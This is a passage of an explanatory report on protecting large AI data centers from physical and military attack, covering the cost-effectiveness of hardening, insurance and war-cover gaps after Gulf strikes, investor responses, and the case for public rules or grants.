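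Energy is seldom the deciding cost. Bernstein estimates that electricity for a gigawatt site costs about $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is a fairly high price. A measure that raised consumption by 1% would therefore cost about $13 million a year. Losing 1% of training time would cost about $85 million a year, based on Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year for owning and running the site.

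Even a small risk justifies the cheapest measures. The transformer shelters cost $30 million and would save $0.7 billion if they prevented a one-month outage, which gives a break-even probability of about 4%. For a one-year outage, it would be about 0.4%. Shelters, blocking devices and five years of off-site copies together cost about $70 million, less than 0.2% of the price of the site. Burying the halls costs more than 40 times as much.

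### What insurance covers

Insurance can't fully replace protection at the largest sites, because they are worth more than insurers will cover. S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* puts the insurable value of a large campus at $20 billion to $30 billion. Some big insurers will each cover only a few billion dollars of that, so several have to share the risk. S&P expects owners to keep covering much of their lost business and computing equipment themselves, often through insurance companies they own. *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half of a large campus's value may be uninsured.

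Risk & Insurance's *Data Center Insurance Capacity Strained as Average Project Values Surge* reports that lenders increasingly want data centers insured for their full value and are worried about the gap in cover. Other guarantees can sometimes fill that gap, as at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana (Carrier Management, 2026).

War is a separate problem because standard commercial insurance policies exclude it. The law firm Bracewell (2026) argues that the exclusion can be disputed when the damaged site is in a Gulf state that isn't a party to the war. Amazon reportedly gave customers about $150 million in credits after the Gulf strikes, and Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* says insurance didn't cover the damage.

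Owners can buy special war insurance, but it became scarce after the strikes. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon says that the annual price of $100 million of cover in the Middle East rose from $250,000 to $5 million (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). The most cover available for a single data center fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, or 0.25% of the cost of a $40 billion site.

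These prices offer a rough check on the worked example. If the premium equaled the yearly chance of losing the full insured amount, the old price would imply about a 1.2% chance over five years and the new one about 23%. Hardening would fail both break-even tests at 1.2% and pass both at 23%. But the premium also includes the insurer's profit and a markup for scarcity, and even a small strike on a $40 billion site could do $100 million of damage. The chance of a $20 billion loss is therefore probably much lower than 23%.

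Losing war cover can hurt an owner even without an attack. Many loans and leases require continuous cover, according to Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026), so a canceled policy can put a company in breach of contract.

### How investors responded

The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused all its investments in Middle Eastern projects after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its sites, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. Other investors were less alarmed. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported in March 2026 that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers had been affected and that operators had rerouted major workloads. A private equity manager told Semafor that interest in European sites was higher than expected.

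Semafor also expected the UAE to remain active, and work on its 5-gigawatt campus has continued despite the reported redesign. Amazon's shares rose after the attacks, partly because analysts thought customers would pay to store data in more places. A cloud company can therefore profit when customers fear losing a site, which may weaken its incentive to harden that site.

### Legal duties

The UK designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, alongside energy and water. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* explains that the EU's NIS2 directive, which sets cybersecurity and resilience duties for important sectors, covers cloud and data center providers. Neither step sets a standard for blast protection. Serck's *'The cloud is physical'* (2026) notes that a UK parliamentary briefing on data center resilience doesn't mention military threats.

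In the United States, owners mostly set their own physical security requirements. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reported in April that the Trump administration had not signaled any new requirements, although experts urged Congress to do more. Some former officials and lawyers suggested security closer to that of nuclear plants. Serck describes other options, including spreading sites across more regions, blast-resistant buildings, and protected cooling and fuel. Jabbour wants governments to plan for attacks that disable several sites in a region, and to let companies temporarily move data across borders in an emergency.

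### Owners' choice or public rules

Owners know their sites best and bear much of the direct loss. The largest companies have cash reserves and sites in many regions, so Carrier Management considers them fairly well placed to absorb an outage. A detailed rule could force owners to buy the wrong protection. For example, a requirement for backup generators would rule out Microsoft's Atlanta design, even though a training run can pause until grid power returns. Rules written for today's racks could be out of date before a site opens.

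The argument for public action rests on losses that owners don't bear. In the worked example, suppose the chance of a strike is 10%. Hardening would save the owner an expected $1 billion, so the owner wouldn't spend $2 billion on it. But it would also save the public an expected $5 billion. A grant of slightly more than $1 billion would make hardening worthwhile for the owner and still leave the public with an expected net gain of almost $4 billion. A rule requiring hardening could achieve the same protection without a grant, but the owner would bear the full cost and might build elsewhere.

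How much protection is worth buying depends heavily on whether the assumed $50 billion is realistic. Jabbour argues for public protection because payments, hospitals and logistics use AI services every day. Stopping a site used only for training wouldn't interrupt those services, so the public loss could be far smaller, unless a government highly values keeping its lead over a rival. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wanted to study how data center failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, which might have helped estimate the loss, but that work stopped during the 2026 government shutdown.

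Owners who expect a government grant may put off protection they would otherwise have bought. Governments can limit this by requiring the cheap measures and reserving grants for expensive ones with large public benefits. They can also share threat assessments, since owners need some idea of the risk to use the break-even rule well.

The new grid rules could be a model for such requirements. They specify how a site must perform during a voltage dip and leave the choice of equipment largely to the owner. A rule for AI sites could likewise set a maximum recovery time for essential services and require regular tests, while letting each company decide whether to meet that limit with stronger walls, spare equipment or another site.
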